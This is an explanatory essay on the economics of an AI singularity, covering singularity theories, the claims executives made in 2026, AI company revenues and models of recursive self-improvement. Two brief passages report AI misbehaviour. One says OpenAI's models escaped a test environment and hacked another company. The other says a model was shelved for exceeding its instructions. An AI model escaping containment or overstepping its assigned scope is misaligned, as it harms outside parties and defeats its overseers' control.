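# The AI singularity and the economics of AI deployment

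## What does the singularity narrative claim?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve so fast that past experience stops being a guide to technology or the economy. This is usually expected to happen because AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build better ones still. For decades the idea belonged mostly to mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers. In 2026 the heads of several large AI companies began to say it described the present. Those companies sell products, raise money and buy computing power, so economics bears on their claim as much as computer science does.

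### From Good to Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good had framed the core of the argument in terms of cost by the early 1960s. Good (1962) supposed that engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but "the baby Newton and better" would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then teach this machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. At that stage, he expected science to develop explosively.

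Later writers quote a more compact version. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which many of them date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

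The word "singularity" comes from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann about technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied the word to Good's idea of runaway machine intelligence. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought competition would drive its development, because each advance in automation brings such an economic, military and even artistic advantage that a country banning it would only ensure that someone else got there first.

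Vinge also described a world without superhuman intelligence, in terms much like those today's economists use. It would have "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Hardware progress might level off because nobody could automate the complex design work.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years, which would give the twenty-first century some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. He attributed this acceleration to two feedbacks: better methods help create the next generation of methods, and people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defined the Singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly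 transforms human life.

Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would arrive in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his reasoning and traces the date largely to an extrapolation of computer hardware, combined with a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society. In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), Kurzweil also factored in an exponentially growing economy, with about a trillion dollars a year already available for computation. Economic growth is therefore an input to his forecast as well as a result of it. He did not expect that growth to fail. In the 2001 essay, quoted in Mises Wire's *Exponential Growth or State-Powered Stagnation*, he wrote that to stop the progression "we would have to repeal capitalism".

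### The claims of 2026

In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was at the "foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk then posted on X that the singularity had arrived, and a few weeks later Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, as The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* recounts. On a podcast released on 25 July, Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

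Altman describes a mild singularity. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that he sees an exponential curve with no single tipping point. He had already written in his June 2025 post "The Gentle Singularity" that "the takeoff has started". He has also said that AI could eventually perform 30 to 40 percent of the tasks people now do at work, according to Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*. That would leave people doing well over half of today's tasks, which is hard to reconcile with Vinge's singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded".

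Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, complained that none of the executives had defined what they meant. He pointed to employers who boast of using AI to cut staff and then quietly rehire people, and doubted that any singularity would come this decade.

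Marcus is right that Altman's remark cannot be tested without clearer definitions. But the rehiring is weaker evidence than Marcus suggests. It reflects how well employers can use AI today, and AI could be speeding up research at OpenAI even while other firms rehire staff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separates progress toward self-improvement from how useful AI is at work. He sees "first stirrings" of self-improvement in current systems, but because they do not keep learning, he compares using them to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

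### Four things that one word covers

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) notes that some definitions are broad enough to cover almost any technology in history, while others require a technology to have fully automated its own improvement. The paper focuses instead on *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up even if human researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing.

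An *intelligence explosion* is a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress, strong enough to take AI far beyond human ability in a short time. In the term's strict mathematical sense, capabilities go to infinity in finite time. *Explosive growth* means economic output growing about ten times as fast as it has historically. Most writers put this faster rate at 30 percent a year or more.

An example with invented numbers helps to separate these. The number of researchers and chips stays fixed, and some measure of AI capability takes 12 months to double. The better AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the remaining problems are twice as hard, so the next doubling takes 12 × 2 ÷ 1.5 = 16 months. If the same changes happen again, the doubling after that takes about 21 months. Progress slows down even though AI is helping to improve AI the whole time.

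If each doubling instead makes research 2.5 times as fast, while the problems still get twice as hard, each doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before. The first takes 12 months, the second 9.6 and the third 7.7, so progress accelerates with no outside help. These times add up to 60 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

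That result depends on the speed-up staying at 2.5 forever. If, after four doublings, the researchers' experiments have to wait for chips and the speed-up drops back to 1.5, the acceleration is only temporary. Cunningham and colleagues think it likely that the strength of the feedback will change in this way. They similarly object to Good's "unquestionably" because the explosion may not follow, even when machines can do all the research, if ideas become harder to find or the loop hits a bottleneck. Kurzweil never claimed the strict version either, writing that growth rates would look nearly vertical but remain finite.

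An intelligence explosion would not necessarily bring explosive economic growth. A system could outdo every human at mathematics and programming while builders, nurses and power companies kept working at roughly their old pace. Explosive growth could also happen without an intelligence explosion. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) shows that a textbook growth model produces a short-term explosion if machines replace labour widely enough, because a shortage of workers then no longer holds back the return on new capital. In principle, machines with merely human ability could cause this. Moll and Imas think the necessary conditions are unlikely to hold in practice.

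Economists describe such relationships with elasticities. An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. If 10 percent more researchers produce 5 percent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. If human labour becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to AI, and firms respond by using only 5 percent more AI relative to labour, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. When it is below one, the scarce input limits total output, and adding more of the plentiful input helps less and less.

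*Total factor productivity* is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and is the usual measure of technical progress. When a country uses 2 percent more of both and produces 3 percent more, its total factor productivity rises by about 1 percent.

### Three links

With these terms the narrative comes apart into three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. AI research feeds on itself, strongly enough to keep accelerating.
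2. The gains reach abilities that are useful outside AI research.
3. Those abilities quickly raise economic output.

Cunningham and colleagues' model has much the same parts. Researchers and AI systems together raise *algorithmic efficiency*, which measures how little computing power is needed to reach a given level of capability. It doubles when the computing power needed halves. Higher efficiency, together with the computing power used for training, makes the next AI more capable, and the more capable AI finds further efficiencies. Cunningham and colleagues derive the exact condition that the elasticities around this loop must meet for it to be able to sustain an acceleration.

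The loop may improve AI unevenly. *Narrow capabilities* are skills in AI research and other easily checked tasks, while *broad capabilities* are skills in the work that makes up most of the economy. Checking whether a program runs faster takes seconds, but finding out whether an AI has negotiated a good supply contract may take a year. Training on the first kind of task may not help much with the second. Cunningham and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI gets better at optimising its own algorithms at an accelerating rate while its usefulness elsewhere grows much more slowly.

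Even broad AI capabilities raise output only when firms adopt the technology and reorganise around it, a process economists call *diffusion*. Some tasks may also resist automation and limit total output, however well machines do the rest. Such a task is called a *weak link*.

Higher output, at the end of this chain, can pay for more computing power and data, which speed up the research at its beginning. Kurzweil's appendix assumed this funding would be available. If AI earns little outside the laboratory, that weakens the research loop as well as the third claim, because the research can use only as much computing power as investors are still willing to finance.

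### Levels and growth rates

Growth rates are hard to judge intuitively. Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in, say, 15 years, then working out the annual rate. If income multiplies by M over T years, the annual growth rate must be M^(1/T) − 1. Doubling income in 15 years requires growth of 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise requires 16.6 percent.

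| Growth per year | Size of the economy after 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the current rate) | 1.35 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

Even a seemingly modest increase from 2 percent annual growth would be a historic change for a rich country. Many people inside the AI industry forecast double-digit growth, which would make the economy many times its present size within a generation.

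The figures in the table also hold only if the faster growth begins at once. Moll and Imas point out that a slow start requires faster growth later. If the economy grows 2 percent a year for the first five of the 15 years, it must grow 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten to double by the end, and nearly 25 percent a year to increase tenfold.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil made no growth forecast of his own, so the economist Arnold Kling supplied one. In *Kurzweilomics* (2005), Kling reasoned that if the rate of innovation doubles every decade, productivity growth should double too, from 3.5 percent a year in the decade to 2005 to 7 percent in the next decade and 14 percent in the one after. By 2025, output per worker would be more than seven times as high, and average income in the United States would have risen from $35,000 to over $250,000 in constant dollars. The figures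 in *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, imply that real output per person rose by no more than about 60 percent.

The sevenfold rise was Kling's inference, so it would be unfair to hold Kurzweil to it. But in 2001 Kurzweil had made a much weaker claim, that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year. FAI finds that between 2002 and 2024 it did so only in 2004 and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic recession. Kurzweil left the paragraph out of later reprints. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he conceded that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s and attributed much of the gap to free digital products, which GDP does not count. FAI argues that if the value of AI is also left out of GDP, it will not yield the taxable income that governments hope will pay their debts.

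Computers became far cheaper and more powerful over those twenty years, but the step from better technology to higher output failed. This is a reason for caution about the third link in the singularity narrative. It hardly tests the first link, because the software of 2010 was not doing research on its own successors. People who expect a singularity can fairly say that the loop they have in mind had not yet begun.

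### Three camps

The physicist Richard Jones describes three scenarios for AI in *The economic impact of AI*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. In the first, "crash and burn", the technology disappoints and AI proves to be one of the largest financial bubbles in history. Jones calls this the contrarian view. In the second, "Excel in prose", language models do for verbal reasoning what spreadsheets did for arithmetic. Businesses adapt their processes slowly, and productivity growth recovers, perhaps doubling, to the levels of the 1990s. He takes this to be close to the consensus of economists and policy makers outside the AI business. His impression is that the third, an intelligence explosion, is a relatively conservative version of what Silicon Valley believes.

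The present debate divides along similar lines. Some people think AI is mostly hype, others expect large economic effects without a near-term singularity, and a third group expects the singularity itself. These positions can overlap. A person can expect a crash without thinking AI is hype, because a technology can prove its worth after a bubble bursts, as the internet did after the dot-com crash. Huang, whose company sells the chips for the largest computing build-out in history, calls the singularity made up.

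The middle camp is also broader than "Excel in prose" suggests. It includes Moll and Imas, who describe themselves as "extremely bullish" on AI. They believe an explosion of capabilities is already under way, but they still consider annual growth of 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than anything above 10 percent. They decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. They therefore disagree with those who expect a singularity mostly about the third link and about timing, whereas other members of the camp doubt that AI research can sustain its own acceleration.

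The middle camp's case is the main subject here. This camp has the most to explain because it accepts that the technology is advancing very quickly but doesn't expect the economy to do the same.

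## What do AI companies sell, and how does it compare with what they promise?

One way to judge between these camps is to compare what AI companies promise with what customers pay them for. In a report for the AI Now Institute, Brian Merchant recounts a 2019 exchange in which the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman how OpenAI, which then had no revenue, planned to earn any. Altman replied that he had no idea. OpenAI had made its investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, "we will ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return".

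OpenAI began selling products without waiting for that system. It and its main rival, Anthropic, now each earn tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly from chatbots, programming tools and pay-per-use access to their models.

### The promises

Altman still planned for superintelligence. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that humanity was close to building it, and that so far this was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He called OpenAI first and foremost "a superintelligence research company". *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes his forecast as several feedback loops running at once, with robots helping to build the infrastructure for more powerful AI. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Altman was thinking about what comes after superintelligence.

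Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made his best-known promise in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works many times faster than a person. He thought this could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. But he rejected the idea that it would transform the world within seconds or days, because experiments take time and institutions move slowly. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, he spoke again about medicine and recalled that his father had died of a disease that later became curable. He also promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make sure new systems are safe, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports.

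These promises about science and intelligence are hard to convert into money, but Anthropic's prospectus does include one figure for the whole economy. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, it cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI's cumulative global impact through 2031 will be $22.5 trillion, which Anthropic considers probably too low. World output last year was $118 trillion, so IDC's figure, spread over six years, comes to about 3 percent of world output a year. That would be a lot for one technology, but even three times as much would fall far short of explosive growth.

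### What brings in the money

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, shows that most of its revenue comes from customers who pay according to how much they use its models, which the company calls "pay-for-intelligence". According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, and about 250 each brought in at least $10 million. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue. Nearly half of sales went through the marketplaces of cloud providers, some of which develop competing models.

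Businesses supply roughly 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls this revenue repeatable but not necessarily contractual, meaning a customer can cut spending by using the models less. Programmers use the models much more than most other office workers do. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that business users who do not write code bring in less than $75 a month on average.

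OpenAI has filed its prospectus only confidentially, so outsiders know less about its mix of revenue. It began by selling to consumers and still earns much of its revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions. Financial Express' *OpenAI's annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* attributes its recent growth to coding software, especially the programming agent Codex (an agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself), as well as to subscriptions and a young advertising business. OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users and two million business customers.

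### How much they earn

Both companies' revenue is usually quoted as a *run rate*, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. According to an unnamed person cited in a Reuters Breakingviews column, which Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of metered sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue. If it had $3 billion of metered sales in those 28 days and $500 million of subscription revenue a month, its run rate would be $39 billion + $6 billion = $45 billion, even if it had earned far less than that over the past year.

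OpenAI counts revenue differently from Anthropic, and the difference misled investors. In late September, Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $70 billion, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) repeated the figure. Investors had used Anthropic's method to estimate OpenAI's revenue at $40 billion, then added 70 percent growth. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* reports that the correct figure was about $50 billion.

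| Company and date | Annualised revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | over $20 billion | Company, through its finance chief |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | over $40 billion | Unnamed sources, via Bloomberg |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | about $50 billion | Press report, no named source |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | over $47 billion | Company |
| Anthropic, end of July 2026 | about $65 billion | Unnamed source, via Reuters |
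| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | about $68 billion | Quarterly revenue in its filing, times four |

The last row is the best supported because it is based on revenue that Anthropic reported to the US securities regulator. The company had left the run rate blank in its first filing, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*.

The latest figures add up to about $118 billion a year, or 0.1 percent of world output. If that total grew by 47 percent every quarter, the rate at which Anthropic's revenue grew in the third quarter, it would reach 1 percent of world output in about a year and a half. The small total today therefore does little to settle the dispute, which is about how long such growth can last.

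### What people use the systems for

The largest study of ChatGPT's users is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), by economists at OpenAI and several universities. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and mid-2025, and used software to classify the messages so that no researcher needed to read them. By June 2025 about 73 percent of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. Practical advice, looking things up and help with writing made up nearly 80 percent of use, and programming only 4 percent.

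Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly programming, made up about a third of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot and nearly half of developers' use of its models in November 2025, according to the January 2026 edition of the company's Economic Index. Anthropic took a million chatbot conversations and a million records of access by developers' software, and used one of its models to match each to a US government list of the tasks that make up each occupation.

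Neither study measures money. A free request for a recipe and a request that starts hours of paid programming each count as one message. OpenAI's sample also leaves out business accounts, and both samples predate most of the revenue growth of 2026. The Economic Index sorts every conversation under a task that people already do, so a new kind of work could hardly show up in it.

### The case that the realistic promise is mundane

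Much of the AI business looks like an ordinary software business. In Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, Rohit Krishnan argues that companies adopting AI have met the same organisational inertia as in every earlier digital project, and that the technology is "beginning to feel like regular IT". The Gradient's 2023 essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* predicts that AI will be transformative in the way the internet was, by raising productivity and changing habits.

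These views can support a more general argument. Customers pay for reliable savings on tasks they already do, while competition and falling prices pass much of the value on to users. Investors reward companies for promising more than their sales justify. If all this is true, the promise AI companies can realistically keep is useful software at a falling price, and promising the singularity is mostly a way to raise money.

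The claim about savings fits many of the products. The Gradient essay likens uses such as customer service and marketing copy to what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson call "so-so" technologies, which replace workers without doing the job much better. It also cites the economic historian Robert Fogel, who found that American railroads added little to growth because they were only somewhat better than canals and roads.

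A product's price shows only the minimum it is worth to its buyer. At $75 a month, an AI product costs $900 a year. For an employee who costs $60,000 a year, it pays for itself if the employee gets 1.5 percent more done. The price is therefore consistent with a gain of 2 percent or 20 percent.

Programming fits the claim less well. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers now spend roughly nine times what they spent a year earlier. They are probably getting more work done, not just saving on a fixed amount, since cheaper programming lets firms commission software that was previously not worth writing. Programming is also one of the main skills that AI research requires, so ordinary customers are paying for progress in the ability that the feedback loop depends on.

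Some customers use AI for purposes other than saving money on existing tasks. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival laboratories that train their own models on the answers of Anthropic's models.

Reliability is the strongest part of the claim. In September OpenAI shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it does what people want. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its assigned scope and stopping it from giving up when it struggles. A more persistent agent can do more, but a business cannot easily use one that exceeds its instructions.

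### Who keeps the value

Prices are falling, as the sceptical argument requires. OpenAI has cut the price of some models to compete with cheaper rivals. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5, released in September, costs customers about 40 percent less per task than the previous model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the company's revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52 percent instead of 47, assuming the same usage.

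But competition has not yet reduced the profit on each sale. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of running its models for customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Marketing and the share taken by resellers reduced this to 66 cents. Anthropic's costs therefore fell faster than its prices, which let it cut prices while widening its margins.

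These margins may not last. Anthropic reports that customers have consistently wanted more than its computers could supply, and a seller in that position has little need to compete on price. The shortage may ease as new data centres open. In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman predicted that the cost of intelligence would eventually approach the cost of electricity. If he is right, and competition forces sellers to pass the savings on, customers would gain far more than OpenAI's shareholders.

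AI companies' revenue already leaves out much of the value consumers get from their products. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked American users how much they would need to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, while a standard ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month and most users pay nothing. Across some 82 million users, that came to a total value of $97 billion for 2024. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 puts the annual figure at $172 billion by early that year.

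Economists call the gap between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay *consumer surplus*. These estimates are good evidence against judging AI by sales alone, although people may overstate in a survey how much money they would demand to give up AI. The estimates also support part of the sceptical argument, since they suggest that users keep most of the benefit, and AI companies cannot spend that share on research for the next model. Even the higher figure is only roughly half a percent of American output.

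### What investors are paying for

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion including employees' options, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That valuation is about 22 times its annualised revenue. The research firm New Constructs thought the company was worth $150 billion, a tenth as much.

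A high valuation for Anthropic need not depend on a singularity, because its sales have repeatedly exceeded its own expectations. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reported that the company's internal target in late 2025 was a run rate of around $26 billion for the next year. Its run rate in the third quarter of 2026 was more than two and a half times that. If revenue quadrupled again, a valuation of $1.5 trillion would be between five and six times annual sales, which is not unusual for a software company.

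This record suggests that what AI companies sell can be "mundane" and still be a large business. Krishnan wrote that businesses were frustrated by how slowly AI was progressing for them, but many have since multiplied their spending on it.

However, Anthropic's growth has slowed. Its revenue rose 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Revenue would grow 35-fold in a year at the first rate and less than fivefold at the second. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for its coding tools is nearing saturation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', and he expects growth to pick up again. If he is right, some of the sales Anthropic lost went to OpenAI, and the market as a whole slowed less than Anthropic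 did. One quarter of data is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Investors seem to watch such figures closely, which they would have less reason to do if they were paying only for the companies' promises. Some lowered their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing some of its finances, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Shares in Nvidia and other AI companies fell when OpenAI's $70 billion turned out to be $50 billion.

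Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as selling investors a plan for recursive self-improvement, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He also thinks the company tried to sound as normal as possible and played down the dangers.

Anthropic's spending supports his reading. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill went to training, research and its own use of its models, while $2.4 billion went to serving customers. The company spent about 36 cents of every dollar it took in on computing that didn't serve customers.

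This is the best reply to the argument that mundane products imply a mundane future. A company can sell help with spreadsheets and use the proceeds to pursue superintelligence, which reverses the order Altman proposed in 2019. The spending shows that Anthropic means what it promises. Neither the spending nor revenue from customers who pay for working code shows whether the research will succeed.

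### Nadella's test

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has proposed judging the AI industry's larger promises by economic growth. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2025, he argued that if AI is comparable to the Industrial Revolution, it should produce growth to match, and he suggested a figure of 10 percent a year. He dismissed companies' own claims to have reached artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

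Nadella had a stake in how AGI was defined, because under the contract then in force, Microsoft stood to lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. His test still has clear merits. It counts a technology only when people outside the industry produce more with it, so no AI company can pass it by announcing a milestone or training a model for a particular exam. It is also demanding, since an economy growing 10 percent a year would be four times as large after 15 years.

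The test bears directly on the third link in the singularity narrative, the claim that AI will quickly raise output, which it has not done so far. It is much less informative about the first link, the claim that AI research is self-reinforcing. It also misses most of the benefit of free chatbots, because GDP leaves it out. Weak links in production could keep growth low even with highly capable AI, so a failed test would not by itself prove that AI lacked general intelligence.

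## Is AI improving itself fast enough to keep accelerating?

Testing the first step in the singularity narrative requires evidence from inside AI laboratories rather than data on economic growth. All sides agree that AI already helps with research there. They disagree about whether each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

In September 2026, a group of economists estimated that AI is not yet improving itself fast enough to keep accelerating. In November, outside evaluators concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speedup. The two groups could both be right, because research can go faster for a while without being able to keep accelerating on its own.

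### Once around the loop

Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback loop into three steps and ask how strongly each responds to the one before.

The *return to research* is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. Research effort combines human researchers, experiments and the AI systems that work on research. Formally, the return is the effect of extra effort on the flow of discoveries, divided by a term that grows as discoveries get harder to make. Nobody can observe either part directly. But when progress has been steady for some time, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and both growth rates can be estimated from data.

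The second step is the response of research effort to AI capability, meaning how much more research gets done when the AI is better and everything else stays the same. The third is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. AI progress can sustain its own acceleration if

return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to raise efficiency by 1 percent. This makes its next model more capable, and the better model adds to research effort, which leads to further efficiency gains. If each gain is 0.6 times the size of the last, the first 1 percent leads to another 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent, and the effect dies away unless the laboratory adds people or chips. If the ratio is 1.2, the gains grow with each round.

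Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. One point on the index is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive versions of Anthropic's model.

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled every year. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes twice as much research effort as the last. For the third step, they use Epoch's data on how models' scores rise with the computing power used to train them, and assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises scores as much as an equal gain in computing power. This gives a response of about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points (6.5 times the natural logarithm of 2).

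So 4.5 points of extra capability have to double the amount of research. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives the threshold in the paper, 15 percent more research productivity for every ECI point. (Exact compounding would give nearly 17 percent, a small difference beside the other uncertainties.)

The remaining step has the least evidence. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported getting four times as much done with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) − 1).

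At 9 percent per point, doubling algorithmic efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as fast, while the remaining problems become twice as hard. These numbers match the first invented example in the opening section, so on this estimate progress would slow down if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing.

### How easily the verdict changes

Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it relies on engineers' self-reports. The figure also describes people's own tasks, and a person who works four times as fast does not produce four times the research if experiments take as long as before. The paper does not calculate the result for a true gain of only twofold, but the same formula gives about 4 percent a point.

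Other inputs are just as uncertain. In the table below, only the first threshold comes from Cunningham and colleagues. The others come from putting different values into their formula. They cite the estimates of algorithmic efficiency, but the fivefold growth of research effort is an assumption.

| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth of research effort | Gain needed per ECI point | Fourfold uplift (9% a point) | Twofold uplift (4% a point) |
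|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% | Too weak | Too weak |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 13% | Too weak | Too weak |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% | Strong enough | Too weak |
| 10 times | 5 times | 11% | Too weak | Too weak |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% | Too weak | Too weak |

The conclusion is reversed in the third row, and the tenfold figure there is worth taking seriously. It is a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that covers every stage of building a model. The threefold figure, from 2024, covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text.

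But the tenfold figure fits badly with the response of 6.5. Together, these figures imply that better algorithms alone add about 15 ECI points a year. Training compute has historically grown four- or fivefold a year, which should add another 10, for a total of about 25. Claude gained only 16 points in somewhat more than a year, so at least one of these figures must be too high. If the 6.5 is too high, scaling it down to fit Claude's record puts the threshold back above 10 percent. Using the threefold estimate instead of the tenfold one predicts about 17 points a year in total, which is much closer to Claude's gain.

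Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had increased 100-fold in six months. If companies are using far more effort to get the same rate of progress, each unit of effort is achieving less and the loop is weaker than it looks.

The most serious weakness in the sceptical verdict is that 9 percent is an average over 16 points. Recent coding tools may have contributed a great deal more than early ones, which may have contributed almost nothing. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those points contributed about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

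### Ideas get harder to find

The older economic argument against an intelligence explosion is that research yields diminishing returns. In a 2020 paper, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required more and more research effort.

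This is good evidence that accumulated knowledge does not make research accelerate by itself, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Chip density doubled about every two years, or about 20 times over four decades, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Although chips got harder to improve, density therefore doubled nearly five times for each doubling of researchers. That rough estimate of the return to research is several times what Cunningham and colleagues assume for AI. Chips did not set off an explosion because a denser chip does little to help design the next one, so the middle step of the loop is close to zero. AI is unusual because that step could become large.

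The same point limits a more recent argument. In "Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?", the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (Moll's co-author) show that AI progress has sped up but that each further unit of it has cost more research money than the last. They estimate an economic model and conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, according to the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion. They think this makes an explosion less likely, and it does compared with a world in which ideas stay equally easy to find. But at the threshold for an explosion, a return to research of 1, each doubling of efficiency already takes twice as much effort as the one before. Rising effort therefore rules out an explosion only if AI adds to research more slowly than the required effort rises.

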